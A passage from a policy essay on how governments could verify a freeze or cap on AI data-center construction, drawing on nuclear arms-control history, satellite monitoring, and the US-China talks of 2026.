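| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

If a government hid ten 10 MW sites and each had a 10% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be 65%. That would deter a government that expected the penalty to equal the gain. Dividing the same chips among a hundred 1 MW sites would help the government only if the chance of finding each site fell by more than a factor of ten. At 1% each, there would be a 37% chance that all hundred stayed hidden.

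Real discoveries aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government's security is perfect, and otherwise each site has a 20% chance of discovery. Each site's overall chance of discovery is still 10%, but ten sites would all stay hidden about 55% of the time, instead of the 35% expected if discoveries were independent. On the other hand, sites in one programme share suppliers and staff, so finding one could lead to the rest.

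MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* relies heavily on people reporting violations. It considers a network spread over tens of thousands of small clusters, each of which would need technicians to set it up and maintain it. MIRI thinks nobody could guarantee that all of these technicians would stay silent. If 10,000 technicians each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the network, there would be a 37% chance that none of them did.

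Combining different kinds of evidence also makes detection more likely. Besides satellite images and suppliers' records, Baker and colleagues suggest searching social media and news reports for signs of hidden construction. If images had a 30% chance of revealing a site, and suppliers' records and human sources had 20% each, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 55%. A government could use all three without inspectors, but it couldn't be sure that its agencies had estimated any of these chances correctly.

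### How much warning there would be

Large data centers commonly take about 18 to 30 months to build. If satellites found a forbidden site six months into construction, the other parties would still have one to two years to object before it was finished. That compares well with the warning time for most of the violations that worry nuclear negotiators.

Power plants can give even longer warning. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* cites an earlier finding that plants larger than 3 GW take about five years to build. Epoch AI expects that a government in a hurry could speed up a chip cluster much more than its power supply. But the government might not need a new plant. According to the same analysis, American companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, enough for a 7.4 GW cluster.

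Chips give much less warning than buildings. Epoch AI says it can take weeks or months to get them running after delivery. Satellite images may not show their arrival. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this is one reason the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that such images were much use for tracking computing power.

The most worrying data hall is therefore one that has power and cooling but few chips. Its owner could fill it with stockpiled hardware in a few months and then start a large training run. An exemption for half-built sites would let governments accumulate such halls legally. Negotiators could reduce the danger by counting a hall's full cooling capacity, used or not, as the model article does, and by tracking chip production from the start.

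### Four forms of false security

An agreement could make its members less safe if it persuaded them to relax. In a classic version of this argument, printed in the Foreign Service Journal (2009), people who falsely believe a threat has shrunk are unlikely to develop other tools against it. Members may also be more likely to cheat if others can't detect violations. For AI, the belief that the threat has shrunk could be false in at least four ways.

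#### The limit holds while AI becomes more capable

Every country could obey a gigawatt cap while its AI systems improved rapidly, just as the superpowers kept to their missile limits while adding warheads. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026) argues that a government can learn little from a total, such as the FLOP used in training, about whether a developer is following more detailed rules. A government can learn even less about this from a total number of megawatts.

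In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that limits on giant clusters may not prevent extinction, because researchers will probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Someone who had worked on the scenario preferred a version of the plan that heavily restricts the supply of computing. He thought these restrictions would also slow the search for better algorithms, and in many cases would gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

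Those figures are guesses, but the mechanism is plausible. It is a good defence of a freeze that also covers chips, but not of a gigawatt cap.

The AI Futures Project would do almost the opposite in Plan A, letting computing grow while severely limiting research on algorithms. It reasons that a secret project can pick up new algorithms from everyone else but has to find its own chips. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this would add "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that companies could turn to dangerous research as soon as the rules collapsed. A construction freeze would leave fewer chips to use this way, so even if models improved during the freeze, its collapse would be less dangerous than that of an agreement that had let computing grow.

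#### Violations go unseen

Nuclear inspections set a discouraging precedent. Baker explains that the safeguards most countries accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were not designed to detect secret facilities. Experts think this was partly because the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them. A handful of states ran secret weapons programmes while inspectors checked their declared sites. An AI agreement without inspectors would rely on intelligence agencies even more.

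Yet a hidden data center would be no easier to find without an agreement. An agreement would make hiding one a violation, and a list of declared sites would help analysts recognise an undeclared one. It would do harm if governments trusted it enough to cut back their monitoring or their own preparations. Legislators could guard against this by demanding better monitoring before they approve an agreement, as the American military chiefs did with the test ban.

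#### Effort moves to whatever the agreement leaves alone

A limit on data centers would push money and talent into better chips and algorithms, much as the test ban pushed nuclear testing underground. Checking that work would take quite different methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking compliance with research restrictions, sorted by whether they look for covert projects, monitor high-risk organisations, check declared chips or limit the spread of dangerous knowledge. Images of buildings would help mainly with the search for covert projects.

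This kind of shift should usually slow developers at least a little, because they build giant data centers expecting them to be worth the money. Some shifts are also fairly harmless. For example, a company gains nothing dangerous by building five smaller sites instead of one large one.

A shift towards efficient algorithms is more serious, because it makes every hidden site more powerful. A freeze could weaken its own verification over time by encouraging research that reduces the number of chips a cheater needs. If the freeze also slowed experiments, that would limit the damage, but nobody knows which effect would be larger.

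#### Pressure for stronger rules fades

A signed agreement lets politicians say they have acted. Public concern might drop once construction stops, and companies that profit from existing data centers would have reason to defend an agreement that suits them. If a moratorium ended the complaints about noise and electricity bills, many of its supporters might lose interest before anyone addressed the risks of the models themselves.

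However, a weak agreement may be the only one available, in which case it would not displace a stronger one. Waiting for people to become more frightened also has a drawback, since each year adds tens of millions of H100-equivalents. An expiry date would help because governments would have to reconsider the agreement when everybody could see how far AI had advanced. But it would also let a government tired of the limits escape them by letting the agreement lapse.

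For a gigawatt cap, unseen violations are probably the least important of these problems, since the cap permits nearly everything a cheater would want. Growing capability is the biggest problem. A construction freeze restrains more, so hidden sites matter more, particularly if the freeze lasts for years.

### Who decides how much doubt is tolerable

However much doubt a government decides to accept, its political opponents will dispute the decision. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, asked why governments agreed on verification for some arms control accords and not for others. In her later book on the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton, she finds that the usual American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debate in ways that made stable agreement harder.

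In her history, Daley explains the dispute over "decoupling", which means muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but estimates of its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, and said that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a government that was caught.

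Both supporters and opponents of a freeze could cite the estimate of hidden AI capacity. An opponent could say that experts can't rule out a secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, while a supporter could say that such a site would be hard to hide and would add only 0.25% to the world's computing power. Both statements are accurate, and a legislator who heard only one would be badly informed.

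#### "Adequate" and "effective"

In the 1970s the official American standard was "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as a stricter test that emphasised on-site inspection.

According to a Cold War study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the word "adequate" suited people who thought small changes didn't matter when both sides already had huge arsenals, while "effective" suited those who still saw value in a slight superiority, or even the appearance of one. SIPRI concluded that catching significant violations in time was the only workable standard.

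People disagree in the same way about AI. Those who expect rivals to catch up within months can accept some hidden computing, but those who expect the first self-improving system to determine the future will see a 1% violation as a possible catastrophe. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether to sign even if they agreed completely about what satellites can detect.

Some officials instead responded to strict standards by asking for simpler limits. In August 1985 an official wrote to the director of the CIA to ask why, with a country as secretive as the Soviet Union, anyone would want constraints "so sweeping (or detailed)" that they required inspections. The official added that there were answers, "but they don't make me feel so good." A similar argument supports a first-step AI agreement with limits simple enough to verify from outside.

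American law is closer to the pessimists' view. The U.S. Code's section on *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on whether the government can verify arms control agreements. The Secretary must assume that the other side could use every concealment measure the agreement doesn't expressly prohibit, and could change its standard practices to impede verification. If that law applied to an AI agreement, the ban on concealment would be essential. SALT I's exception for existing building practices would also look like a weakness, because the Secretary would have to assume that those practices could change.

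Supporters can misuse the standard too. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* describes a dispute about a proposed treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons. The Bush administration had decided that the treaty couldn't be effectively verified, and hawks feared that the Obama administration would reverse this for political reasons and call whatever half-measures it could negotiate "effective". Arms control supporters thought the Bush finding had been political. An administration that wanted an AI deal could likewise claim that satellites could verify it, without mentioning that satellites verify only the buildings.

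Better sensors wouldn't end these arguments. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* observes that political progress can reverse almost overnight, whereas a technical problem stays solved. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, similarly criticises treating arms control as mainly a technical way to make deterrence more stable. Daley suggests testing both sides' claims before negotiating positions harden, using agreed assumptions about the cheater, repeating the tests independently and publishing ranges of uncertainty. Sensitive results could go to a panel both sides trust. These steps would at least make it harder for either side to invent a technical objection or assurance just before a vote.

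### What should follow an ambiguous finding

Most warnings will be about something that might be innocent, such as a warehouse with too many chillers. Suppose that 5% of the buildings on a watch list are hidden AI data centers, and that a suspicious heat pattern appears at 80% of those and 10% of the others. A building with that pattern has only about a 30% chance of being a hidden data center, so a government that made a public accusation each time it saw the pattern would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

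A government that suspects a violation would learn more by asking for an explanation. Suppose a guilty government refuses to give a convincing explanation 60% of the time and an innocent one refuses 10% of the time, perhaps to protect a military secret. After a refusal, the chance of a violation rises from 30% to 72%. After a convincing explanation, it falls to 16%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a question is a better first response than an accusation, and why a refusal should have consequences.

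Proposals for AI agreements barely address this stage. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and leave the response to others. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticises Plan A for the same omission. Under that plan, the United States and China could each destroy the other's computing capacity, but they would have no agreed procedure for settling disputes before doing so. The critique adds that experts would disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous, whereas a missile launch is a clear signal. One of the plan's defenders replied that even unstructured bargaining would be better than the present situation, and invited better designs.

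Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, including closer inspection or the loss of market access. For the model 500 MW article, the steps might be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Unexplained cooling or power equipment | A private question, and a meeting within 14 days |
| No convincing answer at the meeting | Work on the equipment stops for up to 90 days while the host offers documents or a display |
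| Refusal to explain or to stop work | The other party publishes commercial images and suspends some trade in chips or AI services |
| Strong evidence of a large hidden site | The other party suspends the cap or leaves the agreement |

A government might also respond by building as much extra capacity as it thinks the other side has hidden. This would remove the cheater's advantage, and the government could easily adjust the amount to fit the evidence. On its own, though, it would be a poor deterrent, because the cheater would end up roughly where it started. *L* would then be close to zero, and by the formula above cheating would be worthwhile unless detection were certain. The response needs to impose a further loss on the violator, and the violator needs to know that before it starts to build.

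## Why might governments accept outside monitoring before inspection?

An inspector who visits a site to confirm that a government is keeping an agreement can usually learn other things too. A satellite reveals less, so a government might accept a limit that its rival can check from orbit while refusing one that requires visits. Washington and Beijing may not want any limit, however it is checked, and by early December 2026 neither had endorsed one on computing capacity.

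### Proof and exposure

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to stop, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because letting a rival check for cheating also exposes secrets. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the rivals reach no agreement.

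They distinguish an "open" deal, in which the monitored state cooperates, from a "closed" deal, which the other side checks with its own satellites and spies. If we ignore the discounting of future rewards, their condition for a closed deal is:

> [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheater gains from success, and *k* is what the attempt costs. *S* is the value the deal saves both sides, and so the most the cheater can lose by being caught. In the model everyone notices a success, so a cheater that succeeds also loses its reward from the deal.

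Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 20%, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. The deal then holds if τ is at least 38%. Applying the model to AI raises a problem, because Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a pure cost, whereas a data center can earn money. If the forbidden project made a profit of 1 instead of costing 1, τ would have to be at least 63%. The actual threshold would be even higher, because giving up profitable data centers would also shrink *S*.

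Under the model, coarse limits can also tolerate more cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because one hidden weapon matters less when the other side has a hundred.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence fits the theory fairly well. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and judging the size of their guns. It opposed wider inspections because they could reveal that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed these wider inspections, and the powers never agreed on any such limits. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded a few years later, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites.

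Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A government's refusal to admit inspectors to a data center would likewise be weaker evidence of cheating than it seemed, particularly if the armed forces also used the building.

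The theory probably attributes some refusals of inspection to fear of spying when the government had another motive. A government that simply wants to keep its weapons can say that it fears spies, and historians can't always tell whether that was the real reason.

### The building and the computation

Some technologies are much easier to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, on two variables. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which they judge by its physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it from one use to the other. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspecting a widely used technology can expose many secrets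 unrelated to the agreement. The two variables give four combinations:

| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other uses** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles | Inspections are necessary but tolerable: nuclear technology |
| **Many other uses** | Outside monitoring or restricted inspections: warships | A "dead zone" where nearly all efforts fail: cyber weapons, modern drones |

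Agreements on eight of the technologies that are easy to distinguish but widely used had no cooperative monitoring. These agreements include the limits on warships between the world wars.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) put AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. They expected that inspectors would need to examine AI systems to tell military from civilian ones, and that governments would refuse because their armed forces and industries would use the same technology. They suggested regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

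That verdict concerns AI systems, and a limit on data centers could avoid part of the problem. Observers can't use satellites to tell a military data center from a commercial one with the same chips and cooling, so a limit on military sites alone would fall into the dead zone. If the limit covered every large data center, whatever its purpose, observers would only have to distinguish data centers from other buildings. They can do this reasonably well for sites above about 10 MW, though they have some trouble with bitcoin mines.

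| Subject of the limit | Can outsiders distinguish what is forbidden? | How widely used is it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military data centers | No | Very widely | Dead zone |
| All large data centers | Mostly, at large sizes | Very widely | Outside monitoring |
| Certain kinds of computation | No | Very widely | Dead zone |

It also takes longer to convert a building into a data center than to change what a data center's chips are used for. Converting an old mill takes months and brings new equipment to the site. An operator can switch chips from serving customers to training a model by changing the software, which need not change anything outside the building.

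Coe and Vaynman mention a similar way around the problem in a footnote. Between the world wars, the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies might then have been enough to check compliance, because nobody would have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but everyone would have had to do without tractors. A freeze on all large data centers has a milder form of the same drawback. Existing sites could keep running, but hospitals, banks and scientists would also face a shortage of new capacity.

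American officials faced the same problem when they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One wrote in 1967 that a country could often locate another's nuclear facilities by its own means, but usually couldn't determine what went on inside them without inspection. Governments accepted inspectors because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit reveals little about anything else. An AI data center may serve a bank, a drug company and an intelligence agency at the same time. This makes inspection harder to ask for than it was in 1967, and strengthens the case for starting with monitoring buildings from outside.

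### Whether better satellites mean better spying

Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos, which don't move and are easy to see, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. He isn't confident that better technology will make AI easier to verify. The same analysis that detects a forbidden training run could also reveal a laboratory's schedule or the weak points in a country's computing supply from harmless-looking data.

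He describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears such inferences hands over less data, making the other side less sure of its compliance. Politicians on that side demand more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying. Better AI can speed up the loop by extracting more from each piece of data. Governments must also consider what a rival might learn by using future AI systems to analyze records it has already stored.

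Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that technologies that improve monitoring, such as small satellites and AI, don't always make agreements easier to reach.

The argument is much weaker for satellites than for inspectors or for chips that report their own use. A government can withhold its chip records, but it can't stop other countries from photographing its data centers from orbit. The United States and China will do this to each other with or without an agreement, so an agreement that required no other monitoring would expose no new secrets. Daley himself says that commercial satellites and remote sensors can reveal activity without putting anyone inside a sensitive facility.

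An agreement with the usual supporting clauses would still expose some information. A ban on concealment would bar a government from putting its cooling equipment under a roof, so a rival could collect clear pictures for years. With good enough thermal images, the rival might work out when each hall was busy. Site lists would add coordinates and equipment models, which would help military planners as well as analysts. Satellite images are already useful for attacks. In May 2026, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that the United States had sanctioned three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces.

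For data centers, the additional danger is probably modest. They are too big to hide from a country with good reconnaissance satellites, and their owners often announce their locations. Military sites would be the exception, and a government might want to leave them off any list. Negotiators could let each side declare only the location and total cooling capacity of a military site, and give details of individual cooling units only for other sites.

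Daley's remedy for the cooperative channels is "filterability". The inspected side should be able to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed, and the system should separate proof of compliance from everything else. He thinks no one has shown that this can be done against a hostile state. It can't be done for satellites, because no treaty can control what an intelligence agency concludes from its own pictures.

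The political half of his loop does apply to satellites. If legislators decided that images left too much doubt about hidden sites, they might insist on inspections that the other side would reject, and a modest agreement could fail because it lacked them. The comprehensive test ban failed in roughly this way in 1963.

### The case for admitting inspectors anyway

In AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja instead argued for inspecting whole laboratories, on the grounds that rivals can already steal most of what an inspector would see. If so, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspection would weaken security only slightly, and an open deal with far better evidence than satellite images would be possible.

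There is some evidence of heavy leakage. According to Axios, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Governments also sometimes discover that they have exaggerated the danger of inspection. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans dropped their demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections once they realised that they couldn't accept them at home. Under the compromise, as Coe and Vaynman describe it, inspectors got intrusive access to only one missile factory, where a sensor could detect a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones.

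This is a good reason to test inspection early, perhaps first at a purely commercial site. It doesn't show that governments would accept inspectors throughout their leading companies, where military secrets are at risk as well as trade secrets. An inspector might learn which facilities do military work, something a stolen training method wouldn't reveal.

American policy may also weaken the argument over time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends new standards to protect models from theft and help for companies in stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. If those measures worked, companies would keep more secrets and have more to lose by admitting inspectors.

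Inspections would expose different things in the United States and China. American data centers mostly belong to private companies, so a Chinese inspector would mainly threaten trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are riskier for a state that controls the press and conceals more about its economy and armed forces. An American inspector in China might learn more about the state than about its AI. Outside monitoring avoids both risks, so it is easier for the two governments to accept, even though it verifies less.

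### Who gains from an equal limit

A limit can be a bad deal for one side even if checking it reveals no secrets. The United States has far more computing power than China and would keep that lead for as long as a freeze lasted.

Letting both countries add the same number of gigawatts would have a more complicated effect. Suppose the United States started with ten times China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents and each country then added 5 GW. Suppose also that new American sites matched Colossus 2, with 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that new Chinese sites used Huawei chips and matched Bayin Ulanqab, with 560 per megawatt.

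| | United States (millions of H100-equivalents) | China (millions) | Ratio | Gap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18.0 | 1.8 | 10 to 1 | 16.2 |
| After 5 GW each, with these chips | 23.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 to 1 | 19.3 |
| After 5 GW each, with equally good chips | 23.9 | 7.7 | 3.1 to 1 | 16.2 |

The American lead would fall by half as a ratio but grow in absolute terms. Each government could tell its public that the deal was fair, but opponents at home could cite the other number against it. The bottom row shows why China might ask for better chips as part of any limit on power. The parties could instead aim for equal computing, which would require about 2.1 MW in China for every American megawatt. That ratio would change as Huawei's chips improved, and satellites couldn't measure it.

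China's advantages are in electricity and construction, and it has been adding power plants much faster than the United States. IFP wants Congress to make sure that the United States has enough electricity to stay ahead in AI and that companies can build data centers there. A limit on megawatts would therefore restrict China's advantage and leave American companies free to improve their chips.

For now, though, that may not hurt China much, because it doesn't have enough chips to fill new buildings. It would hurt more as China's chip industry grew. China might accept a limit lasting two or three years but refuse one lasting ten, while the United States would prefer the longer limit.

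China may also want to catch up before it agrees to anything. Vaynman and Volpe observed in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it reached parity with the United States. In the United States, IFP recommends, among other things, tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to extend the American lead and leave more time to manage the risks. A Chinese official could reasonably see an American offer of a freeze as part of the same plan.

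#### Unequal eyes

China can also see more than the United States can, because far more information about American data centers is public. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they pressed for cooperative monitoring, which the Soviet Union resisted. The same dispute is likely over lists of data centers. An American list would reveal little new information, because most of it is already public, so China would gain less from an exchange than the United States would.

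China has capable reconnaissance satellites, so it could monitor a bilateral limit. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which both host large data centers, would depend more on commercial images or on what their allies chose to share. The May sanctions show that a government can penalise a company for selling images to customers it disapproves of. A wider agreement would be safer for such countries if the parties promised not to restrict sales of images of declared data centers, or paid for a shared archive. Otherwise, these countries would be accepting a limit that only the great powers could check.

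### Diplomacy in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and talked about AI at each meeting. The meetings began in Beijing in May, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the main statement on relations was that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". AI came up only lightly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, and neither government's account mentioned the wider competition over technology.

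Chinese and American specialists differed in tone. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and called the long-term prospects promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that a slowdown would affect most, endorsed the message. The employees asked for the ability to slow down, but their letter didn't commit anyone to doing so or specify a limit.

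IFP's analysis of the letter shows that the letter's supporters could be far from wanting a construction freeze. It calls "pacing" vague and proposes defining it as moving chips and staff away from the riskiest automated research once that research passes a set threshold. The chips would instead be used to serve customers or for safety work. The analysis treats a ban on data centers as an example of the badly designed policy that might follow if governments don't prepare. An American government that took this advice would want to know what the chips were being used for, which satellites can't show.

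Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The presidents then agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, although ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese account still referred to AI.

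In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the September measures as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and might prevent an accident from escalating. The September measures have no means of verification or enforcement, and they wouldn't restrain either country's AI development. A channel for reporting incidents could still help a later agreement, because officials would already know whom to ask about an unexplained building.

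The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that phrase is very vague.

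On the same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A bilateral limit wouldn't be a global rule, but Trump seems unlikely to welcome one soon. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described warm relations between the leaders but unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American restrictions on AI chips to test the détente.

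Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published a paper through the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international AI safety. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI into claims that each can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can work on the problem together, but it doesn't commit either government.

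None of these accounts records either government offering or accepting a freeze, a power cap or a limit on chips. Both governments say that AI carries risks and that humans should stay in control, but neither has said that its own country should have fewer data centers.

It may therefore be too early to worry about the details of verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, in arms control generally, two sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully design its enforcement. Daley agrees that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. Coe and Vaynman would answer that rivals often already have that interest but fail to act on it because they can't check each other safely. For AI, both problems seem real, but the lack of shared interest is more pressing while each government hopes to win.

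Interest can appear quickly, however. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by the New Books Network, argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. A government that waited for such a moment to start preparing would have few options ready. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring foreign computing power, and that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Developing the monitoring needs no consent from China and would be worthwhile even if the talks produced no agreement.

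## Does a first agreement without inspectors lead to one with them?

The nuclear record only weakly supports the idea that agreements checked by satellite prepare governments for inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that put inspectors at missile bases 15 years after SALT I, and a change of leadership in Moscow explains the timing better than SALT I does. Once inspections had begun, though, more followed quickly.

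### From SALT to START

The two governments began negotiating a successor to SALT I in the year they signed it. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, trace what came next:

| Agreement | Signed | Years since the previous one | How each side checked | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972 | | National technical means | 1972–1977 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 7 | National technical means | Never, though both sides observed it until 1986 |
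| INF Treaty | 1987 | 8 | The same, plus site visits and resident inspectors | 1988–2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 4 | The same, plus more detailed inspections and displays of weapons | 1994–2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 19 | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | 2011–2026 |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, 2,692 in total. The Pentagon set up an On-Site Inspection Agency, whose official history describes five kinds of inspection:

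| Inspection | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Count the missiles and equipment at declared sites | The first 60 days |
| Elimination | Watch the other side destroy its missiles | Three years |
| Closeout | Confirm that a base had stopped its missile work | Within 60 days of a notice |
| Short notice | Look for banned missiles at declared sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five |
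| Factory gate | Check what left one plant in each country | Up to 13 years |

American teams made 114 baseline inspections in those 60 days and Soviet teams made 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. General Roland Lajoie, the agency's first director, took a team to the Kapustin Yar missile range that August, where several of his inspectors sheltered from the rain inside a missile canister. Lajoie recalled in *The INF Treaty* that four years earlier, as a military attaché, he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of the place.

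Up to 30 inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and up to 30 more lived beside a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. They could patrol the perimeter but not go in. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. The second stages differed by only 20 cm, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Inspectors therefore measured and scanned the railcars leaving the plant, and eight times a year they could pick a missile and look inside its canister.

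Posting inspectors at the gates of data centers could be a useful middle step for AI. They could count the servers going in without seeing what the servers compute. They would also catch the replacement of old chips with new ones, which satellites mostly miss.

#### Why Moscow agreed

The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years, so American demands can't explain why the Soviet Union accepted them when it did. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in September 1986 his government signed the Stockholm Document, which let small teams of foreign officers inspect large military exercises. The INF Treaty followed 15 months later. SALT II, an agreement without inspectors, had just collapsed. If such agreements had been leading steadily to ones with inspectors, Soviet acceptance should have come while the earlier agreements were working.

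But Moscow had accepted some access before Gorbachev. In 1976 it signed a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers used for jobs such as digging canals. The treaty promised access to the sites of such explosions, according to the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*. In 1979, during talks on a full test ban, Soviet negotiators also accepted an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *Science & Global Security*) reports that Washington then withdrew its offer because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

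Earlier agreements probably made the INF Treaty easier to write, because it kept national technical means and a joint commission for disputes, both familiar from SALT. But those agreements don't seem to have made Soviet leaders want the treaty.

The link between one treaty with inspections and the next is stronger. American officials told Congress in 1988 that the INF Treaty was a precursor to START, and NTI's *INF Treaty* calls the treaty an example for START I. START I had a 74-page protocol on inspections. It also limited each side to 6,000 warheads, while SALT I hadn't tried to limit warheads.

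### The 150-kiloton limit

The 1963 test ban did not limit the size of underground tests. On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They had failed to agree on strategic weapons and wanted evidence that their summit had succeeded.

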